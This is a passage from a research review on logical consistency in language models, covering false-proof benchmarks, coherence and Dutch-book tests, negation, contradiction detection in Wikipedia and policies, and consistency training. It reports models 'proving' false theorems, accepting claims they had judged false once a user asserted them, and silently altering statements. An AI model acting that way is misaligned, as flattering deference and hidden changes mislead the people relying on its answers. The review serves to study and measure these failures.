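Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a proof of a false statement must contain a mistake. For BrokenMath, Petrov and colleagues changed problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into false statements that still looked plausible. One problem originally asked for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that it has none. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the altered problems, and the final set had 501. The researchers counted how often a model "proved" the false statement instead of noticing that it was false or correcting it.

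GPT-5 did best but still produced false proofs 28.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it reduced its rate by 34 percentage points. Training the small model Qwen3-4B further, mostly on examples of how to handle false statements, reduced its rate only from 55.5% to 50.9%.

The best models have since largely stopped doing this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, BrokenArXiv, which now uses claims that recent papers have refuted. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses and never claimed to have proved a false statement. In 77 responses it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said it couldn't find a proof. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, never claimed to have proved a false statement on that edition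 either.

Other models are less reliable. A response scores three points for saying that the statement is false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, one for changing it silently, and none for claiming a proof. A model that always admitted failure would therefore score 66.7%. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored only 39.8%. Argon was nevertheless better than Opus 5.5 at finding correct answers to research questions that month, so greater skill at mathematics evidently does not guarantee greater honesty about failed proofs.

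The two tests are not directly comparable. BrokenArXiv prompts models to "try to prove" a claim, which makes admitting failure easier than a plain instruction to prove it would. Still, GPT-6 Astra's 91 admissions show that a model can avoid endorsing a false statement just by recognising that it has no proof, even if it doesn't know the statement is false.

### Whether the model can tell

When a model endorses a bad argument, it may lack the logical knowledge to tell that the argument is bad. Or it may have that knowledge, but have learned in training to say what people tend to approve of instead of using it. Several tests could help distinguish these two cases.

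| Test | Expected if the model cannot tell | Expected if it can tell but defers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same argument in a new conversation, without giving the user's opinion | About as many mistakes | Far fewer mistakes |
| Say that a stranger wrote the argument, not the user | Little change | More criticism |
| Look for a signal of validity inside the model when it endorses bad arguments | No reliable signal | A signal that the argument is bad |
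| Reward criticism of bad arguments on a few subjects, then test other subjects | Little improvement | Quick improvement |

Researchers would also need to strengthen the internal signal and see whether the model then rejects the argument, because the model might have the signal without using it.

Evidence from the first kind of test suggests that models often defer. In an account published in Stuff (2026), researchers describe having models write true and false statements about films and books, then check them in a separate conversation. A user then repeated the false statements to the models as if they were true. Models sometimes accepted claims they had already judged false. In RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a news article on what appears to be the same work, a researcher says models can "internally recognize" a false claim. The method described in Stuff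 shows only that they recognised it in another conversation. Du and colleagues' results are similar in that their models had already answered every question correctly.

A model may change its answer because a user's claim is evidence, rather than to please the user. Changing its answer might be reasonable if the model was only slightly sure. For example, the statements that competition problems ask people to prove are almost always true, so a model that can't decide whether one is true should probably assume it is. Presenting the same claim as a stranger's helps distinguish the two explanations. If the model treats the claim purely as evidence, its answer should depend little on whether the user or an equally reliable stranger made it.

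BrokenMath offers evidence for both explanations. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 47% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original problem, but only 21% when it had solved it. Lack of ability probably explains many of its false proofs. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were nearly equal, at 43% and 41%, so its false proofs look more like a habit of accepting whatever the user asks it to prove.

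Petrov and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B to disprove the false statements, and it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. They take this as clear evidence that the model defers to the user. The result shows that the instruction determined which side the model argued for, but a model that couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones would also follow the instruction. Asking neutrally whether each statement was true or false would have been more informative.

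The first explanation fits belief bias better, because nobody in those experiments stated an opinion for the model to agree with, and the models' internal directions for validity and truth overlapped. But Qwen2.5-32B overcame most of the bias when it could write out its reasoning, so it was able to judge the arguments and failed to use that ability when it answered immediately.

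## How consistent the answers of current models are

### Tests that need no answer key

Researchers had to know the right answer to tell whether a model had accepted a false theorem or an invalid argument. They can test a model without knowing the right answer by comparing its answers with each other. Most such tests make one of four comparisons.

| What the researcher compares | Example | What consistency requires |
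|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words or surroundings | "How likely is rain tomorrow?", with and without a remark about coffee | The same answer |
| A claim and its negation | "The parcel came on Monday" and "The parcel did not come on Monday" | Probabilities that add up to 100% |
| Premises and their consequences | "A golden retriever is a dog", "Every dog is a mammal" and "A golden retriever is a mammal" | Accepting the third claim after accepting the first two |
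| Probabilities of related events | Rain tomorrow, and both rain and wind tomorrow | A second probability no higher than the first |

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) is the source of the premises about golden retrievers, and it generates such tests automatically from databases of facts. None of the four comparisons needs an answer key, because the requirement for consistency is the same whichever answer is true.

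A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, though it doesn't show which. Incoherent probabilities are wrong in a similar sense. Suppose a model gives event A a 60% chance and its only alternative, B, a 50% chance. Changing these to 55% and 45% makes the forecast more accurate whatever happens. If A happens, the squared errors add up to 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 instead of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, and if B happens, they add up to 0.605 instead of 0.61. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a general result that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast does better in every case.

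Passing a test proves much less. A forecast of 90% for A and 10% for B is coherent, but if B happens, its squared errors add up to 1.62, compared with 0.61 for the incoherent forecast.

A model can also pass some consistency tests by never committing to a conclusion. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave four small models 204 sets of premises and asked separately whether the premises implied a conclusion and whether they implied its negation. Answering yes to both is a contradiction, but answering no to both is correct when the premises leave the matter open, so a model that always says no never contradicts itself. Qwen2.5-3B hardly ever contradicted itself, but it committed to a verdict on only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B committed on 79.4% and gave incoherent probabilities on every problem. These models are tiny by current standards, but a larger model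 could pass the test the same way.

### A claim and its negation

*Beyond Calibration* uses 160 short texts, and exactly one of three labels applies to each. For example, the labels might be that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For every label, models were asked whether it applies and, in a separate prompt, whether it does not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions. Answering no to both questions in a pair is always a mistake, because a label either applies or doesn't.

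With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of the pairs and accepted both in 4. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.293. Li and colleagues took these probabilities from the model's first token, "yes" or "no". When they asked the model to write out its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.122, and the model accepted both claims more often (47 pairs) than it rejected both (10 pairs). The incoherence therefore came partly from the method of measurement. This is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues' way of calculating a model's degree of belief from its replies, because another reasonable method can give a different number.

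The researchers also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 when it judged each label separately. People make a similar error, according to support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability. Their estimates for a claim and its negation add up to about 100%, but their estimates for three or more alternatives add up to more. Qwen3.8-27B erred in the opposite direction, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 0.71 on average.

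Some models give more coherent probabilities than people do. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 100%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what percentages they understood by words such as "likely" and "unlikely". If someone takes "likely" to mean 70% and "unlikely" to mean 20%, the total is 90%, which is 10 points short of 100%. The models' totals for opposite words were consistently closer to 100% than people's were.

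Models do much worse when a question with "not" in it asks for a name rather than a yes or no. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a correct answer to the second question. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

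The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. This is surprising, since knowing that Madrid is the capital ought to make it easier to avoid saying "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues looked for the reason inside four of these models. They found that the word "not" weakened the signal for the original answer and strengthened a favourite alternative of the same type, such as Paris. This method fails if the original signal is too strong, or if the favourite is the answer the model should avoid. By contrast, some psychological research suggests that people first think of the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude.

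These models could name the capital of Spain and usually give an answer of the right type, but they couldn't reliably apply the word "not". People seldom ask what isn't the capital of a country, so the training text may have contained few such questions.

### Applying a rule or recalling an example

A model may also follow a logical rule only where its training text discusses the rule. In a famous 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a person and asked whether it was more probable that the person had a certain job, or that the person had that job and also belonged to an activist group. Many people choose the second, which can't be more probable because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

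*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev 500 times on the original problem and 500 times on an edited version. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited version. The same rule solves both, so Jev can't have been applying it consistently. The original wording was probably familiar, since many texts explain the answer.

General-purpose models follow the rule more reliably. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. But all five often failed a less well-known requirement, that a probability should keep moving in one direction as a "dose" increases, and reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of cases.

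Moore's paradox allows a closer look at the difference between recalling a rule and working something out. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence is consistent, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. Asserting it is absurd because people who assert that it is raining present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies this.

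In Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, twelve models judged whether statements by a character called Robin made sense. The researchers took 200 simple claims, such as "the side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". Nearly all the models accepted the first kind most often and the flat contradiction least often, with Moore's kind in between. People rank them in the same order. (The exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned before answering.)

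The models were responding to more than a memorised string of words. Paraphrasing the second half of the sentence generally made it no more acceptable to them. When Robin was a pupil who read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added "but I don't believe that", acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. It should rise in this case, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing it.

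But the models' judgements did not seem to come from thinking about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations Robin might be in and asked each model how likely Robin was to say the odd sentence in each. In a separate prompt, they told the model that Robin had said it and asked which situation was likely. One situation was like that of someone who has seen proof that a glass walkway is safe but can't believe it. Most models judged that Robin would not say the odd sentence there, but when told that Robin had said it, they treated this situation as a possible explanation, even though others, such as reading aloud, fitted better. Such mismatches became more common in every model family when the models reasoned before answering.

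In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. If so, the models got the rule from philosophers' writings. Still, they applied it correctly to new sentences and mostly recognized when it didn't apply, so they have logical knowledge in the modest sense that they can follow a rule.

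### Betting against a model

Checking one rule at a time can miss an inconsistency that involves several answers. The Dutch book theorem gives a way to check all the answers together. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against someone who accepts bets at those odds.

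*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) treats probabilities as prices for bets that pay $1 if they win, as in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe. In its example, someone who gives A a 60% chance and B, the only alternative, a 50% chance should be willing to pay $1.10 to bet on both, but will get back exactly $1.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how incoherent a model is by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee for each dollar staked:

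profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on that event, where a negative stake is a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The inner part finds the worst outcome for the bettor, and the outer part finds the bets that make this worst outcome as good as possible. The total stake can't exceed 1, because otherwise the bettor could multiply the profit just by betting more.

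In one case, a model forecast the next day's change in a share price, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a change between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last number should be the sum of the other two, which is 0.7833. A bettor who can trade at these probabilities can buy a bet on each narrow range and sell one on the wide range, with each bet paying a third of a unit if it wins. Buying the two bets costs (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3 = 0.2611, and selling the third brings in 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722. If the change falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one of the narrow ranges and pays out a third on the wide one. If it falls outside, no bet pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011.

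The same number is also the most that any single probability has to change to make the probabilities consistent. Here, raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 is enough.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (one company's shares on one date). Each model saw the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events, such as the return falling inside or outside a certain range. Each question was put in a separate session, as if different users had asked. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. To make Mistral's answers coherent, at least one probability had to move by about 20 percentage points on an average stock-day. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, did better than much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

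Even this model became less coherent when the questions had more logical links. In one experiment, Andrews and Sarkar asked it about two companies' shares and included joint events, such as both falling sharply on the same day. Adding these questions raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which was more than the model's original score. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. The model was still less coherent on the sets with tighter logical links.

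Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and most of them increased the model's incoherence, by up to a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from notes expressing optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%. A model could reasonably treat a hunch as weak evidence, but it should then adjust all its probabilities to match. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

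The incoherence almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions in a single prompt. Filbry and colleagues found much the same with three other models, using forecasting questions such as whether a film would get a rating of at least 95%. They tested 30 scenarios for violations of basic laws of probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the share of scenarios with a violation fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

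These results show that models know the laws of probability better than their separate answers suggest. They don't show that a model's beliefs were coherent all along, because a model that can see its earlier answers can work out the later ones from them. The results also make it harder to treat logical knowledge as a property of one large set of stored beliefs. A model can draw the right conclusions within each conversation, but no shared record keeps its conclusions consistent across conversations.

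### The law of total probability

Some questions have a direct answer and an answer by cases, and the two should agree. If X is some event and z stands for each of the possible cases, the law of total probability says that

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X given z).

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used this law to test seven models, most of them among the strongest available. In one problem, the models were given three sources' reports on whether a textile factory would close, and how often each source had been right before. The correct probability of closure was 0.307. One of the sources, a newspaper, had a 0.258 chance of being careful and a 0.742 chance of being careless. The factory had a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper was careful and a 0.374 chance if it was careless. Combining the two cases gives the same probability of closure, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The models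 had to estimate each of these five probabilities in a separate prompt.

For each problem, Potash subtracted the log-odds of the answer by cases from the log-odds of the direct answer. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
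| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their answers by cases by less than 2 percentage points on average. The two models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used nearly 17,000, so longer reasoning doesn't explain their lead.

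A gap may come from the wording of a question or from judgements that really don't fit together. To separate these, Potash asked some of the questions in three ways: "What is the probability that…", "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". If a problem's gaps are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average out to zero, and the wording is probably to blame. If the gap is 0.3 every time, rewording won't remove it. In general, the persistent part is estimated by

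persistent incoherence² = average of r̄² − σ²/3,

where r̄ is a problem's average gap over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. Subtracting a third of that variance removes the noise that remains after averaging three numbers. (The persistent figure can exceed the average gap because squaring gives extra weight to a few large gaps, as happened with DeepSeek V4-Pro.)

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap came from wording, so asking it several times and averaging the answers would help. Gemini's judgements stayed inconsistent however Potash asked. The figures for persistent inconsistency are rough because they rest on only 83 comparisons. For Claude Opus 5.5, the data are compatible with any value from 0 to 0.14.

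All seven models did well on invented problems that included every probability, with average gaps of at most 0.055, so they could evidently do the arithmetic. The gaps were largest when the sources were described in words, such as "almost always correct", and the question was about a claim with several parts. Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.80 on these problems.

People tend to overestimate the probability that several things are all true, as in the conjunction fallacy. On claims with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers also tended to be too high compared with its answers by cases, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be too low. If models simply inherited their incoherence from human text, their errors should go in the same direction as people's, so Potash suspects each model's own training is responsible.

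### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

Potash compared the answers with the known correct probabilities and found that, within every model, incoherent answers were also less accurate. The rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error in the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two put the problems in the same order. When the gap was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less.

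Part of this relation is a matter of arithmetic. If two answers to the same question are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth:

size of gap ≤ error of direct answer + error of answer by cases.

With a gap of 1, at least one of the two answers must be off by 0.5 or more, but we can't tell which from the gap alone. On problems with large gaps, the worse answer was usually the direct one for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the one by cases for Claude Haiku 5.5. A small gap doesn't guarantee that either answer is accurate, since both may be wrong by the same amount.

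The relation also holds between models. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, than in coherence. This correlation doesn't show that coherence makes forecasts accurate, because better training could improve both.

Answers that stay stable when the text around a question changes are also more likely to be accurate. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a harmless sentence in front of each question. For instance, they added a remark about tourists at an ancient castle to a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then scored how similar the two groups of answers were. They tested 16 models on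 six sets of questions, and another ten models on one of those sets.

On arithmetic problems, a correct answer had a higher stability score than an incorrect one in 92% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Repeating the original question and checking for agreement gave 86%, and asking the models how confident they were gave 53%. The stability score ranked the correct answer higher in 82% of comparisons on short factual questions, but in only 60% on school statistics questions.

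The statistics questions did worse partly because, on many of them, models gave the same wrong answer whatever sentence came first. Wu and colleagues suggest that these questions trigger misconceptions that several models share. Rewording a question cannot expose such an error, and asking related questions will not expose it either if the model applies the same false rule to all of them.

Consistency tests therefore can't settle whether a model has anything beyond a record of what people say. If every author had complete and consistent views, a model that only reported the share of authors who agree with each statement would pass perfectly. A logical inductor, by contrast, is still somewhat incoherent at any given time.

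## Finding contradictions in texts and removing them from a model

A developer who wants a more consistent model can correct the text it learns from, correct its answers, or change how it is trained. To correct text or answers, the developer has to find the contradictions and then decide which side of each one is wrong.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Developers train language models on Wikipedia, which volunteers continually correct, so the contradictions that remain are worth counting. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that looks for them in the English edition. In one example, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492.

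An ordinary fact-checking program could stop as soon as it found a passage that confirmed 1515. CLAIRE has to keep looking for a passage that denies it, and it can't compare everything with everything. The researchers' estimates imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion separate facts, which make roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs. CLAIRE therefore takes one fact at a time:

1. A language model splits a passage into short statements that make sense on their own.
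2. CLAIRE searches Wikipedia for passages related to one of these statements and puts the most relevant first.
3. It works out which person or thing an ambiguous name refers to, and gets explanations of specialist terms, such as the tie-break rules in tennis.
4. It uses what it has found to search again, within a limit of ten steps.
5. It gives the statement a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that something in Wikipedia contradicts it.
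6. A person reads the evidence and decides.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. That is 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%, or between 38 million and 122 million facts across Wikipedia. The true rate is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. This rate doesn't measure how many facts are false, because when two statements conflict, both count as contradicted, and one of them may be true.

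The researchers also collected 331 contradicted facts from Wikipedia's more important articles. More than half of the conflicts were about numbers, and in 23% of all cases the two numbers differed by only one, often in a date.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors then each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The test was small and used articles that the researchers already knew to contain several contradictions, so editors would find fewer in a typical article.

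CLAIRE does less well without a person to check its work. Given one contradicted fact and one uncontradicted fact picked at random, it gave the contradicted one the higher score 75.1% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. This measure is called the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and CLAIRE's was the highest of the three automatic systems tested. The test was harder than checking random facts, because the researchers had already removed facts for which a search found nothing that seemed to conflict.

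Many false alarms came from missing context. The systems mixed up people who shared a name, and CLAIRE sometimes treated a rounded number, a translated title or a statement about a different year as a contradiction. It could also flag "Alice believes Earth is flat" as inconsistent with "Bob believes Earth is round", although both statements can be true. To avoid that mistake, a system must keep track of who asserts what, as Jaśkowski's logic does.

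### Detection with newer models

Semnani and colleagues used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.1, which are now old. Newer models are good at recognising a conflict when given the relevant documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 2,293 claims, each with its own set of documents, and used the model's judgements to decide whether some of the documents supported the claim while others contradicted it. These decisions were correct for 93% of the claims. The method found 90% of the real conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the answer key.

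These figures can't be compared directly with CLAIRE's because Gemini didn't have to search for anything, and because about half of the conflicts came from datasets whose makers deliberately put false details into documents.

Contradictions are still hard to find in a collection much smaller than Wikipedia. In *CLASH* (2026), As Sami, Tang and colleagues looked for them in workplace policies. They count two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no action would satisfy both. One local government's policies contained 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs. To narrow these down, a language model added a sentence of context to each clause and made up another clause that would contradict it. The program used the made-up clause to help find similar real ones. For example, if a rule forbids leave in an employee's last two weeks, the program looks for a rule that allows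 it. A language model then judged the most promising pairs.

The researchers had planted 100 contradictions in a local government's policies and 50 in a university's. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the system found 76% of those in the government's policies and 86% of those in the university's. Showing GPT-5.1 the five clauses on either side of each clause it was judging reduced false alarms from 29 to 5 for the government and from 29 to 6 for the university. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next, so a clause read alone can seem to contradict a rule when it doesn't. In the government's policies, the models found most of the contradictions within a single document but little more than half of those between documents.

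The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's policies and two in a US Defense Department personnel manual. One university policy tells people to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", and another requires a different form for the same report. Nobody knows how many real contradictions these documents contain, so we can't tell how many the system missed.

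### Planted contradictions

In these tests, the program's only task was to find contradictions. A model given another task may miss them. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid gave sixteen open models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, a chain of five rules: if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on up to X₅. The prompt stated that X₀ is true but X₂ is false, which contradicts the first two rules. The researchers then asked whether X₅ is true. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

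The seven models without special training in reasoning usually followed the chain and answered "True". Together they gave one correct answer in 840 attempts. The nine reasoning models did better, scoring from 7.5% to 72.5%. Most of the sixteen models could follow a chain of 128 rules almost perfectly when it contained no contradiction, so the difficulty wasn't in following rules.

However, the prompt gave no instructions for handling conflicting premises, and "True" is not an absurd answer, because in classical logic X₅ follows from these premises (and so does its denial). Rescher and Manor's method gives a better reason to prefer "Indeterminate". The premises have four maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one of X₀, the first rule, the second rule, and the statement that X₂ is false. Only the last subset implies X₅, so X₅ is not an inevitable consequence. A model that answered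 "True" might have missed the contradiction, or noticed it and interpreted the question differently.

A test on tax calculations has clearer instructions and includes stronger models. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) told six models to calculate someone's tax, or to return no answer if the facts didn't determine it. They inserted contradictions into the cases. In one case, a married couple filed both joint and separate tax returns for 2017. In a separate prompt, they asked the same models to check whether the facts of each case were complete and consistent.

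| Model | Correct on unaltered cases | Gave no answer to contradictory cases | Reported the contradiction when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 1% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93% | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 7% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 43% | 77% |

The four most accurate models seldom withheld an answer. On 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they returned the same answer as for the unaltered case, with no sign that anything was wrong. Yet they could recognise most of the contradictions when asked to look for them. (GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without reasoning first, which probably explains their poor accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also withheld answers to many unaltered cases, so it was probably just unsure.)

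Larger models therefore also miss contradictions while doing another task, mostly because they don't check for them. Sadowski and Chudziak largely corrected this by having each model check the facts for contradictions and withholding its answer if it reported one. This withheld answers in 71% to 83% of the contradictory cases and lowered accuracy on unaltered cases by at most about 5 percentage points. Most of the remaining failures involved someone described as having a child but no dependents, which is not always a contradiction because tax law counts a child as a dependent only under certain conditions. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at noticing contradictions unprompted.

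### Repairing a model's answers

After finding conflicts among a model's answers, a program can change the answers with the lowest confidence scores. BeliefBank (2021) and ConCoRD (2022) were early systems of this kind. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) describes the general approach. The model answers a set of related questions, and a separate program called a constraint solver flips some of the answers until the set is consistent, or nearly so.

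The solver needs a penalty for flipping each answer. A natural choice is the logarithm of the odds, which makes the penalty larger when the model was more confident in the answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.4 to "an albatross can fly", and the solver has the rule that birds can fly. Without the solver, the model would accept the first statement and reject the second, which breaks the rule. The solver can repair this in three ways.

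| Repaired answers | Answers flipped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bird and can fly | "Can fly" | ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 |
| It is not a bird and can't fly | "Is a bird" | ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 |
| It is not a bird but can fly | Both | 0.41 + 2.20 = 2.60 |

(The totals in the last row use unrounded values.) The repair with the lowest total accepts that an albatross can fly, which is true. It uses the model's knowledge that an albatross is a bird to correct the model's mistake about flying.

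With the same two numbers and the same rule for a penguin, the solver makes the same repair, and the result is that penguins can fly. A better-informed model would still lead to an error. If the model gave only 0.01 to "a penguin can fly", the penalty for flipping that answer would be ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60. The solver would then keep the answer that a penguin can't fly and change the other answer to say that a penguin isn't a bird.

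Letting the solver break the rule for a penalty doesn't help either. If the penalty is below 0.41, the solver keeps the original answers, which are right about the penguin but wrong about the albatross. If it is any higher, the solver gets the albatross right and the penguin wrong. The two birds have identical numbers, so the solver has to treat them alike. The mistake is in the rule, and to find it the solver would need a source that is given more weight than the rule, such as a reliable report about penguins. This is the ranking problem again, because logic can't determine which source deserves more weight.

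### Training a model to be consistent

A solver has to run every time someone asks a question. Calanzone and colleagues instead trained models to follow the rules themselves. Their method, LoCo-LM, adds a penalty to the training. For a rule that one statement implies another, the penalty is

loss = −ln(1 − p₁(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the two statements. The product p₁(1 − p₂) is the probability of the only combination that breaks the rule, in which the first statement is true and the second is false. (This treats the two answers as independent.) For the albatross it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the penalty is −ln(0.46), or 0.78. Raising the probability that an albatross can fly to 0.9 would reduce the penalty to 0.09.

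But the model could reduce it further, to 0.06, by lowering the probability that an albatross is a bird to 0.1. The researchers therefore also supplied known facts, including that an albatross is a bird, and penalised the model for giving them low probabilities.

The researchers tested this on Macaw-Large, a small question-answering model, using facts about seven subjects for training and 85 for testing. The original model's answers followed the rules in 83% of the cases where they applied. ConCoRD's solver raised this to 91%, and LoCo-LM raised it to 99%. LoCo-LM also raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for ConCoRD. Its advantage over ordinary training disappeared when the researchers supplied most of the facts the model otherwise had to infer.

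Consistency with one kind of rule doesn't guarantee consistency with another. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on implications, it followed them almost perfectly but gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation only 1% of the time, down from 34%. Adding a penalty for inconsistency under negation raised that rate to 82%, though the model then followed implications less well.

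The method also assumes that the rules are correct. Calanzone and colleagues expect a model trained on their example, the albatross rule, to infer that a cockerel can also fly. That is roughly true, but the same inference about a penguin would be false. The researchers warn that incorrect rules can make a model less consistent, and that someone could use invalid rules to steer it towards the conclusions they want.

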